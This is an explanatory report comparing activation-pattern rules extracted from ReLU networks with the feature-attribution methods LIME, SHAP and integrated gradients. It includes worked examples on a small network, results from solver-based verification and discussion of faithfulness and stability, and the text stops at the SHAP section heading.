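# Activation-pattern explanations of deep networks compared with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

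## What are activation-pattern explanations and feature attributions?

Activation-pattern explanations and feature attributions are two ways of explaining why a neural network produced a particular output for a particular input. Such explanations are needed because a trained network is a long calculation with anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. An activation-pattern explanation records which of the network's internal units were on and which were off, and often turns that record into a rule that any input putting those units in those states gets the same output. A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a column in a loan application, a number for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three well-known feature attribution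 methods.

### Neurons that are on or off

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a chain of layers in one direction, from input to output. The layers in between consist of hidden neurons, whose results normally stay inside the network. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the result. Training sets the weights and biases. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

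The most common activation function has long been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces all others with zero. A ReLU neuron with inputs v1 to vp, weights w1 to wp and bias b outputs max(0, w1v1 + … + wpvp + b). *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) still describes ReLU as widely used in modern architectures.

A ReLU neuron can be described as on or off because the function has a flat half and a sloping half. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, call a neuron on for a given input when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero. This is the neuron's activation state. It doesn't record the size of the output, so neurons that output 0.01 and 300 are both on.

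An activation pattern is the list of these states for one input, covering either every hidden neuron or a chosen subset. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) defines the full pattern as a string of ones and zeros with one entry per hidden neuron. Gopinath and colleagues studied a network from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so its full pattern has 300 entries and about 2 × 10^90 conceivable values. Far fewer can occur, but Cheng and colleagues warn that in a trained network the full pattern may be nearly unique to each input, which is one reason to use a subset.

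Gopinath and colleagues justify using a list of on and off neurons as an explanation by comparing the network to ordinary software. A program full of if-statements takes different paths for different inputs, and an engineer who knows the path knows a good deal about why the program behaved as it did. A ReLU works rather like an if-statement, and the activation pattern records which branches the calculation took. The researchers hypothesize that these branches contain a significant part, if not all, of the logic of a feed-forward network.

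An activation rule goes further than the record by pairing a condition on some hidden neurons with the claim that every input meeting the condition gets a stated output. The 2019 paper calls these rules decision patterns, or layer properties when the neurons all sit in one layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the abbreviation NAP for specifications built from active and inactive neurons. In *Prophecy*, a software tool that grew out of the 2019 work, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) allow conditions to include thresholds on a neuron's value, such as "at most 5.02", as well as whether the neuron is on or off. Researchers usually find such rules by running many inputs through the network and looking for neuron states that go with one output.

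### A network small enough to work by hand

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and four hidden neurons. All its biases are zero. With the neurons renamed A to D, the whole network is:

- A = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- B = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B)
- D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B)
- y1 = C − D, and y2 = −y1

A and B form the first hidden layer, and C and D form the second. The network predicts the class with the larger output, so it predicts class 1 when y1 is positive and class 2 when y1 is negative.

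For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, neuron A's sum is 1 − (−2) = 3, which is positive, so A = 3. Neuron B's sum is 1 + (−2) = −1, which ReLU turns into B = 0. In the second layer, neuron C gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.5 and passes it on, while neuron D gets −0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = −1.5 and outputs 0. Hence y1 = 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 and y2 = −1.5, so the predicted class is 1. The activation pattern is A on, B off, C on, D off.

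The same arithmetic for a few other inputs gives this:

| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | C | D | y1 | Class | States of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | on, off, on, off |
| (2, −3) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | on, off, on, off |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | on, on, on, off |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 | on, on, off, on |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | off, on, off, on |

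The first two inputs have the same full pattern, although the values of their active neurons all differ. A and B are both on for the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3), but these inputs belong to different classes, and their patterns differ only in C and D. A partial pattern therefore determines the class only in some cases, so it matters which neurons are included. Four neurons could have sixteen patterns, but this network can produce only six. For example, C and D can never be on together, because C requires 0.5A to exceed 0.2B and D requires 0.1B to exceed 0.5A.

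Definitions differ on whether a neuron is on when its sum is exactly zero. Gopinath and colleagues work through the input (1, −1), for which the sum in neuron B is 0, and their definition counts B as off. The definition in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* would count it as on. The choice changes the reported pattern but not the function. The input (1, −2) avoids this problem.

### Scores for the input

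A "feature" here is one part of the input, and the person asking for the explanation chooses how to divide the input into parts. A feature is usually a column in a table, while in an image it may be a single pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels that the method treats as one unit.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, defines attribution formally. For a network F and an input x with n features, an attribution is a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the features being absent. Such a reference is hard to avoid, because crediting a cause with an effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and nothing in a network defines what it means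 for a pixel to be absent. For object recognition, the paper uses an all-black image. For the small network, the obvious candidate is (0, 0), where every neuron is off and both outputs are zero.

The methods compute their scores differently. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages the effect of adding each feature over all possible orderings of the features. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input and uses its coefficients as the scores. Integrated gradients adds up the network's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

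In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into contributions from its features. They use "explanation" more broadly, to include rules, examples and counterfactuals as well. By these definitions, an activation rule is an explanation but not an attribution, since it contains no number for any input feature.

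For the prediction at (1, −2), one possible rule is that the class is 1 whenever neuron A is on and neuron B is off. A set of scores for the same prediction might attribute 0.5 of the output y1 = 1.5 to x1 and 1.0 to x2. The score for x2 is positive although x2 is negative, because a score gives the direction in which the feature moved the output, and a lower x2 raises y1 here. Another attribution method or baseline could divide the 1.5 differently.

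### Class activation maps are something else

Searches for "activation" and "explanation" together mostly return class activation maps, whose name resembles "activation-pattern explanations" only by coincidence. A class activation map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the regions that support a given label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known variant, which applies to image networks whose layers produce feature maps, small grids that show where in the image some visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid in the last such layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper.

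Grad-CAM combines the output values of hidden neurons into a map of the input. It does not record which neurons were on or produce a rule, so Sarpong and Commey classify it as a feature attribution. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such maps, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note that "activation" can refer to a channel in an image network, a patch in a transformer or several other things, and that comparisons become ambiguous unless the term is defined. In this report, "activation pattern" always means the on and off states of hidden neurons.

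### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the network computes. A clear, plausible explanation can still be wrong about the network. This can matter legally. A US lender that turns down a loan must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that when a model made the decision, those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's output.

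Everyone agrees on the general idea, but it is harder to turn into a measurement, as the scores 0.5 and 1.0 from above show. One natural check is to remove a feature, here by setting it to zero, and measure how far y1 falls. Without x1, the input becomes (0, −2) and y1 falls from 1.5 to 1.0, a drop of 0.5, which equals the score. Without x2, the input becomes (1, 0) and y1 falls from 1.5 to 0.3, a drop of 1.2, while the score was 1.0. The scores are slightly unfaithful if each is supposed to predict the effect of removing that one feature. If they are supposed to divide up the 1.5 with nothing left over, they are fine, and replacing them with the measured drops of 0.5 and 1.2 would fail because those add up to 1.7.

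Published measures differ in much the same way. Sufficiency tests whether the network's confidence survives when only the features that an explanation picks out as important are kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the confidence drops when those features are deleted. Explanation infidelity perturbs the input and compares the change in output with the change that the scores would predict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, "faithful" leaves open what the explanation asserts and which comparisons should test it, so the disagreement doesn't show that one measure is right and the others are broken. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

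Their analysis covers scores and selected sets of input features, not rules about hidden neurons. A rule is tested differently, by searching test data for a counterexample or trying to prove that none exists. For example, a single input that turns A on and B off but gets class 2 would refute the rule given above.

Stability is a separate property: an explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter much changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) calls this robustness and asks that similar inputs get similar explanations. It measures this by searching a small neighbourhood of an input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. Some definitions also require the predicted class to stay the same, as in the attacks on attributions that *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes.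 An explanation can also change when the input does not. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) studies attribution methods with random components, which can return different scores for the same prediction on two runs. Changing settings such as the baseline can have a similar effect.

A method can have one of these properties without the other. If it returned the same scores for every input, it would be perfectly stable but useless. A network may also respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open how stable an explanation should be in that case, and suggest that it depends on the purpose. An engineer tracing an error through the network needs to see its erratic behaviour. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon it models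 may prefer an explanation that varies less than the network's output.

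## How does a pattern of on and off neurons become a rule?

A full activation pattern may be nearly unique to one input, so a rule that lists every neuron could explain only a single prediction. Gopinath and colleagues get a more useful rule by removing neurons for as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the output. Proving that guarantee is the computationally demanding step, because a network accepts infinitely many inputs and they can't all be tested.

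### From a partial pattern to a rule

A partial pattern gives a state, on or off, for some neurons and leaves the rest free. An input X satisfies the pattern σ if N(X) > 0 for every neuron N listed as on and N(X) = 0 for every neuron listed as off. Let P be a condition on the output, such as "the class is 1", and let F(X) be the network's output for X. The pattern is a rule for P if:

for every input X, σ(X) implies P(F(X))

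Many patterns pass this test, so Gopinath and colleagues choose among them by minimality and support. A rule is minimal if removing the condition on any one neuron would make it false. Its support is the probability that an input satisfies the pattern, which they estimate by counting matching inputs in a training or test set, since the true distribution of inputs is usually unknown. For networks too large for a proof, they suggest requiring only that the rule's precision (the share of inputs satisfying the pattern that get the claimed output) exceed some threshold.

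On the small network with neurons A to D, a few lines of algebra prove that "A on, B off" implies class 1:

- A outputs ReLU(x1 − x2), so A is on exactly when x1 − x2 > 0.
- B outputs ReLU(x1 + x2), so B is off exactly when x1 + x2 ≤ 0.
- With A on and B off, C receives 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, so C is on.
- D receives −0.5(x1 − x2), which is negative, so D is off.
- Hence y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2) > 0 and y2 = −y1 < 0, which gives class 1.

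The rule therefore amounts to two inequalities on the input, x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which together define a wedge covering a quarter of the plane. The rule is also minimal. Without the condition on B, the input (4, 3) would satisfy it, but the network assigns that input class 2. Without the condition on A, the input (−1, 0) would satisfy it, but all four neurons are off there and both outputs are zero, so class 1 doesn't win.

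However, the rule doesn't cover all of class 1. The input (1, 0) also gets class 1, but B is on for that input. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, "A on, B off" covers about 57% of the inputs that get class 1.

### Input properties and layer properties

"A on, B off" translates into inequalities on x1 and x2 because A and B receive the inputs directly. C receives 0.5A − 0.2B, which depends on x1 and x2 differently for each combination of A and B states. Once those states are fixed, this sum is a linear expression in the inputs. The same reasoning applies layer by layer in a network of any depth, provided that the pattern fixes the state of every neuron that feeds directly or indirectly into the ones it lists.

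Gopinath and colleagues call a rule with this form an input property. They prove that each neuron in the rule adds one linear inequality on the input. The inputs that satisfy the rule therefore form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Standard linear programming software handles such sets efficiently.

A layer property specifies whether certain neurons in one hidden layer are on or off, and puts no conditions on earlier layers. For the small network, Gopinath and colleagues give the example "C on, D off", which implies class 1. The condition on D is redundant because C and D can never both be on. "C on" alone implies class 1 and covers every input that gets class 1, including (1, −2), where B is off, and (1, 0), where B is on.

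A layer property is a union of input properties, one for each combination of states that the earlier neurons can take. This union may not be convex, or even in one piece. For example, the pattern "C off, D off" implies that both outputs are zero. The inputs (−1, 0) and (2, 1) both satisfy it, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), turns D on and gets class 2.

This makes layer properties more general and harder to read. When a network has two inputs, an input property is a shape one can draw, while a layer property groups inputs by what the network has computed from them. In the digit experiments of Gopinath and colleagues, input properties collected images that looked alike, while layer properties collected the same digit written in different ways. They also warn that a layer too close to the output may give an uninteresting rule that covers every way of reaching the class. "C on"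 has this defect because, in the small network, it is equivalent to y1 > 0.

### Dropping neurons with a solver

Finding the rule with the fewest neurons would require checking every admissible pattern, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the size of the network. Gopinath and colleagues settle for a minimal rule, which they find greedily from a single input. They use a solver, a program that either proves that a rule holds for every input or finds a counterexample. Their solver is a version of Reluplex, an existing solver for ReLU networks, that they modified to hold hidden neurons in given states.

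1. Run the input through the network and record its full activation pattern.
2. Ask the solver whether this pattern implies the output. If it doesn't, add the output condition itself to the pattern and stop.
3. Free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. As long as the proof succeeds, continue with the layer before it.
4. When freeing a layer makes the rule false, restore that layer. Then try to free its neurons one at a time, and leave free each neuron that the proof doesn't need.

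For the input (1, −2), the recorded pattern is A on, B off, C on, D off. As the algebra above shows, the rule still holds without the conditions on C and D. Removing A and B as well would leave no conditions, so the procedure restores them and tries removing each separately. Both are needed, so the final rule is "A on, B off". The researchers calculate that the procedure makes at most as many solver calls as the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the largest layer. The resulting rule is minimal, but another rule may be shorter or cover more inputs.

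The method was tried on a small classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. The network had ten layers of ten neurons. The 22 input properties listed for it vary widely in how many images satisfy them. The one with the most, for the digit 6, fixed the ten neurons of the first layer and one neuron of the second, and 3,904 images satisfied it. Eleven of the 22 covered fewer than 20 images each. One rule for the digit 9 fixed all hundred neurons and covered a single image, so it was little more than the activation pattern the method started from.

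### Learning rules from recorded states

The second method in the 2019 paper calls the solver far less often. It records the states of the neurons in a chosen layer and the network's output for each of a large set of inputs, then trains a decision tree on these records. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Here each question is whether one neuron is on, so every path from the first question to a prediction is a candidate layer property.

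For the small network, the paper uses five inputs and the states of A and B:

| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The tree separates the inputs with A on and B off, which all get class 1, but it can't separate (1, 0) from (4, 3), whose activations differ only in C and D. The method discards such mixed paths, sorts the rest by support, and passes them to the solver.

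A rule with no exceptions in the data may still have exceptions elsewhere. When the solver finds one, the method strengthens the rule by also fixing the state of every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the recorded inputs satisfying the rule. The stronger rule still covers those inputs, but it may exclude others outside the data. If it still can't be proved, the method fixes the entire layer to the states of one satisfying input. If that fails too, the method discards the rule. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding the counterexamples to the data and training a new tree, but this could take too many solver calls.

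The counterexamples also reveal inputs on which the network is fragile. For the digit classifier, Reluplex found some images that were close to a training image and had the same listed neuron states, but a different predicted digit.

### What the solver proved about a collision-avoidance network

The largest test in the 2019 paper is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take measurements such as the distance to another aircraft, its direction and both speeds, and choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of the system's 45 networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer.

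The rule examined most closely is for the advisory "clear of conflict" at layer 5. It covered 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data, although an appendix table gives the number as 109,147. At the same layer, the best rule for each of the four turn advisories was much narrower, covering between 120 and 2,133 inputs.

Reluplex proved the rule only after the researchers had strengthened the tree's version to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proof then took five minutes. With two neurons free, the proved rule allows four of the layer's 2^50 possible patterns, so it is much narrower than a short condition on a few important neurons.

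The paper doesn't report the strengthened rule's support, so it is unclear how many of the 109,417 inputs the rule still covers. If all the extra conditions came from the first strengthening step, the rule covers every one of them and excludes only inputs outside the data. The second step could have excluded most of the 109,417. The paper mentions two refinement steps, which suggests the second was used, but that step would have fixed all 50 neurons. The strengthened rule covers at least 195 of the recorded inputs, because another of the paper's proofs established that every input in a region containing those 195 satisfies it. The formal guarantee therefore applies to a narrower rule than the one that fits the data and has a support of 109,417.

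Gopinath and colleagues also split the layer-5 rule into input properties by adding the states of the earlier neurons. They extracted patterns for 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs and proved all 3,600 resulting rules at an average of one minute each, or about 60 hours of solver time. Each rule covers one or two recorded inputs, but it holds for a whole convex region, including inputs that nobody had recorded.

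To make the regions readable, the researchers used linear programming to fit a box inside each one, with a lower and an upper bound for every input. In one box, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the other aircraft's direction is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, and the drone's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86. The remaining two inputs, the other aircraft's heading and speed, must each equal a single value. Experts on the system confirmed several such statements, including some based on high-support patterns that the solver had failed to prove within 12 hours.

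A rule can speed up other proofs. To prove that every input in some region gets "clear of conflict", an engineer can prove that every input in the region satisfies the layer-5 rule, and that every input satisfying the rule gets that advisory. For one such requirement, this took 7 minutes, while a direct proof took 31. Two other requirements were harder because the layer-5 rule covered only part of the region, so the researchers divided the work into many parallel checks. For one of these two, the longest parallel job took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours.

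Some uses don't need a proof. In another experiment on a more accurate digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues stopped the calculation early whenever an intermediate layer satisfied a rule, and returned the rule's class. They kept only rules that were at least 98% precise on validation images. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### Thresholds on neuron values

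On and off states don't record the size of a neuron's output, so the *Prophecy* tool also learns rules with thresholds, such as "neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 1 is at most −1.43". The values can be negative because the tool can read a neuron's sum before ReLU. As with on/off rules, the tool records a layer, trains a decision tree and keeps the paths that have no exceptions in the training data. It can look for rules that imply a particular class, a correct classification or a mistake.

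Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an MNIST classifier that ends in two fully connected layers, the first with 32 neurons and the second with ten. They report these example rules:

| Conditions on | Layer | Claimed output | Support in training data | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On and off states | 32 neurons | correctly classified 2 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
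| Neuron values | 10 neurons | correctly classified 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Neuron values | 32 neurons | wrong classification | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Recall is the share of inputs with the claimed output that the rule covers. The on/off rule covers fewer than one in five of the correctly classified 2s, and about one in nineteen of the test images that satisfy it is an exception. All three rules had 100% precision on the training images, so the drop on test images shows that a lack of exceptions in the training data is not enough reason to trust a rule.

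The first two rows are not a fair comparison of thresholds with on/off states, because the two rules concern different digits and different layers. The choice of layer probably explains much of the threshold rule's advantage. That rule, for the digit 5, uses the ten-neuron layer, which is the last one the paper describes and has as many neurons as there are digits. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to stay below 1,800. This is close to requiring that 5 have the highest score, which is how the network picks its answer anyway. The third rule does use values from the 32-neuron layer, but it predicts mistakes, which are rarer and probably harder to capture.

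*Prophecy* also automates the proofs, using a newer solver called Marabou. For each class, the tool picks the rule with the highest support and finds the smallest and largest values of every pixel and every neuron in the layer among the training images that satisfy the rule. Marabou then checks each competing digit in turn, looking for an input within these limits for which the network ranks that digit above the correct one. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool narrows the neuron values to those of a single image, and finally narrows the pixels to that image as well. The last check always succeeds but proves nothing new, because it covers only an image the network has already classified correctly.

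A successful proof therefore guarantees the rule only inside a box around the training data, and an unusual image could satisfy the rule but fall outside the box. The value rule for the digit 5 was the closest to the output, and Marabou proved it within its box in 15 seconds at the first attempt. For the digit 2's on/off rule, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

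### Searching for minimal rules for a whole class

The greedy method starts from one input, and a decision tree may divide a class among hundreds of rules. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead look for one rule that covers as much of a class as possible. They call this a NAP (neural activation pattern) specification.

Their starting point is a vote. If at least a chosen share of a class's training inputs, say 99%, turn a neuron on, the rule lists it as on. If at least that share turn it off, the rule lists it as off. Otherwise the neuron stays free. This tends to produce very long rules, because a neuron may be on for nearly every image of a digit without having any effect on the result. Geng and colleagues describe three ways of shortening them:

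- *Coarsen* frees one neuron at a time and calls Marabou. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free, and otherwise it goes back into the rule. This takes up to one call for each neuron.
- *StochCoarsen* frees a random group of neurons at once. If the shorter rule passes, the search continues among the neurons that are left. This takes far fewer calls.
- *OptAdvPrune* does without the solver until the end. It generates adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them, and keeps the neurons whose states in these examples differ from the rule.

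*OptAdvPrune* starts from the requirement that a correct rule exclude every adversarial example. If an example differs from the rule in only one neuron, removing that neuron from the rule would let the example in, so the neuron must stay. If it differs in several, at least one of them must stay, but the example doesn't show which, so the method keeps them all. It may therefore keep more neurons than necessary, and it can also miss necessary ones that no adversarial example happened to expose.

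Geng and colleagues tested the methods on a breast-cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and an MNIST classifier with four layers of 256. The table gives the results for one class from each, where coverage is the share of the class's test inputs that satisfy the rule:

| Classifier and class | Method | Neurons in rule | Solver calls | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Vote only | 102 | 1 | 81.40% |
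| | *Coarsen* | 31 | 102 | 95.35% |
| | *StochCoarsen* | 42 | 47 | 92.34% |
| | *OptAdvPrune* | 61 | 1 | 89.37% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Vote only | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| | *Coarsen* | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| | *StochCoarsen* | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| | *OptAdvPrune* | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Removing neurons raised coverage considerably, as expected, since dropping a condition from a rule can never reduce the number of inputs it covers. On the digit 0, *StochCoarsen* had about six percentage points less coverage than *Coarsen* but needed 33 solver calls instead of 751. The trade-off was similar for the other breast-cancer label and the digits 1 and 4. The paper's appendix lists results for the remaining digits, but it repeats many of the same figures, so they add little evidence.

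A rule with 480 conditions is still too long for a person to make sense of. "Minimal" means only that the search could not free another neuron, and one class may have several minimal rules of different lengths. The rules found may not even be fully minimal, because a neuron stayed in the rule whenever Marabou reached its limit of five minutes per call.

Geng and colleagues designed these rules mainly as specifications for verification, where engineers normally try to prove that the prediction doesn't change within a small neighbourhood of a known input. With a maximum change of 0.2 per pixel, these neighbourhoods covered no MNIST test images. The activation rules covered most of the images, because images of the same digit can have similar activation patterns even when their pixels differ a lot.

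Test coverage is a better guide than volume to how general a rule is. For the digit 0, the paper estimates that the shortest rule covers a region about 10^8 times as large as the original one, based on boxes fitted around a central training image. But these boxes have 784 dimensions, one per pixel, so a box grows by that factor if each side becomes about 2.4% longer.

The strength of the guarantee also varies. Geng and colleagues accept a rule if every input that satisfies it gets the right class, but they also accept a weaker version that guarantees this only for inputs near a reference input. An image farther away can satisfy the weaker rule without being covered by the proof.

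Verification at this scale is hard because a solver may have to consider both states of every free neuron, and Geng and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they estimated rules over the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers instead of proving them. For five classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the rules from *OptAdvPrune* fixed between 661 and 1,863 neurons and covered between 23% and 41% of the test images. These rules rejected every adversarial example the team tried. This is a fairly weak test, since *OptAdvPrune* chooses neurons because they expose adversarial examples, and the longer rules from the vote also rejected all of them.

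### Trees that combine several neurons

All of these rules test neurons one by one, but a network's later layers work with weighted sums of many neurons. The oblique trees in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) are closer to how those layers work, because each node tests whether a weighted sum of activations is above or below a threshold. "Sparse" means most of the weights are zero, so each test involves only some of the neurons.

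One method cuts the network in two at a hidden layer, keeps the first part and trains a decision tree to replace the second. Training starts from a tree with random weights and improves its questions a few at a time, while a penalty on the weights pushes as many as possible to zero. A larger penalty gives a smaller tree that is usually less accurate. A path through the finished tree is a list of linear conditions on hidden activations, so it is an activation rule in a broad sense. The whole tree is a surrogate model for the later layers, and no solver checks that the two agree.

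On photos from 16 ImageNet classes, the image network VGG16 had a test error of 6.79%. Hada and colleagues replaced everything after its last convolutional layer, which has 8,192 neurons, with a tree of 39 nodes that used 1,366 of them. Its test error was 7.90%. A smaller tree, with 31 nodes and exactly one final answer per class, used 408 neurons and had an error of 9.56%. These trees are "sparse" only in a relative sense, since each of the first tree's 19 questions must involve about 70 neurons on average, and each of the second's at least 27.

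The tree and the network could have similar error rates but reach their answers in different ways, and they could even be wrong about different photos. Hada and colleagues therefore tested the tree by intervening in the network. If a question in the tree gives some neurons positive weights and others negative weights, setting one group to zero forces every input down the same branch. They used this to work out which neurons to switch off so that the tree would assign every photo to a chosen class, or never assign one to it. When they switched off the same neurons in VGG16, the network's predictions changed as the tree predicted in most cases. This is evidence, though not proof, that the tree had identified neurons that matter to the network's decisions. The exceptions show that the tree is only an approximation of the network.

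## How do LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients compute their scores?

An activation rule starts from the states of hidden neurons. LIME and the general form of SHAP use only the network's outputs, while integrated gradients also uses the network's gradients. The table gives their scores for the small network at the input (1, −2), where y1 is 1.5. The first row needs no baseline, and the others use (0, 0).

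| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit to nearby values | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LIME with features kept or removed | 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| SHAP, exact | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The first row contains slopes, which give the change in y1 per unit change in a feature. The other rows contain contributions, which compare the input with the baseline, so x2 can have a slope of −0.5 and a contribution of 1.0.

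### LIME: a weighted fit to perturbed inputs

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is "model-agnostic" because it treats the model as a black box, so it works on a neural network or any other classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) assume that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME therefore fits a linear surrogate model near that input and reports the surrogate's weights.

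The surrogate usually doesn't use the network's own input features. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then describes every variation of the input by a list z′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present and 0 that it is absent. An absent superpixel is a grey patch. The procedure is:

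1. Choose at random how many parts to keep, and which ones. Repeat this N times.
2. Convert each list z′ into an actual input z and run the model to get its output f(z).
3. Give each sample the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ is the width of the kernel. Samples far from x count for little.
4. Find the linear model g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all samples, plus a penalty Ω(g) for complexity.

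For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use a penalty that is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares. Their image example uses K = 10.

LIME can show that a classifier relies on a quirk of its dataset, even when its accuracy is high. One text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME gave high weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

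The computing time is mostly spent running the model N times. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

### What a LIME weight means

The meaning of a weight depends on how the samples vary. Suppose the samples are made by slightly changing the values of the input (1, −2) to the small network. While x1 − x2 stays positive and x1 + x2 stays negative, y1 equals 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, so any linear fit to such samples gives the weights 0.5 and −0.5, whatever the kernel. The weight of −0.5 means that raising x2 from −2 to −1.9 lowers y1 from 1.5 to 1.45, but we can't determine from the weight alone how much of the 1.5 is due to x2 being −2.

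LIME's original on/off samples answer that second question. If "absent" means zero, there are only four possible samples. The last column shows their weights for straight-line distance and σ = 2:

| Features present | Input | y1 | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | (1, −2) | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| x2 only | (0, −2) | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.29 |

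No linear model of the ones and zeros fits all four outputs, because adding x1 raises y1 by 0.5 when x2 is present but by only 0.3 when it is absent. If each sample is used once and the model has a constant term, the best fit is −0.08 + 0.45z1 + 1.11z2, which predicts 1.48 instead of 1.5 at the original input. A very wide kernel would give weights of 0.4 and 1.1. A very narrow one would give 0.5 and 1.2, which are the drops in y1 when each feature is removed alone.

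For tables, the LIME software by default sorts each numerical column into four bins, divided at the quartiles of the training data. A feature counts as "on" if the sample's value falls in the same bin as the original value. In a loan model, a weight of 0.2 for income then means roughly that the predicted score is 0.2 higher for samples in this applicant's income bracket than for similar samples outside it. The weight doesn't measure the effect of an extra dollar or the difference between two incomes in the same bracket.

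LIME groups an image's pixels into patches called superpixels and gives each patch a single weight. The weight doesn't show which pixels inside the patch matter, and changing the patches changes what the weights measure. Some behaviour can't be explained by the presence or absence of patches, however the pixels are grouped. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". They also warn that a model may be too non-linear for a faithful linear explanation even close to the input. They suggest showing users the error of the linear fit on the samples, which gives some indication of this problem.

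### SHAP: averaging over orderings

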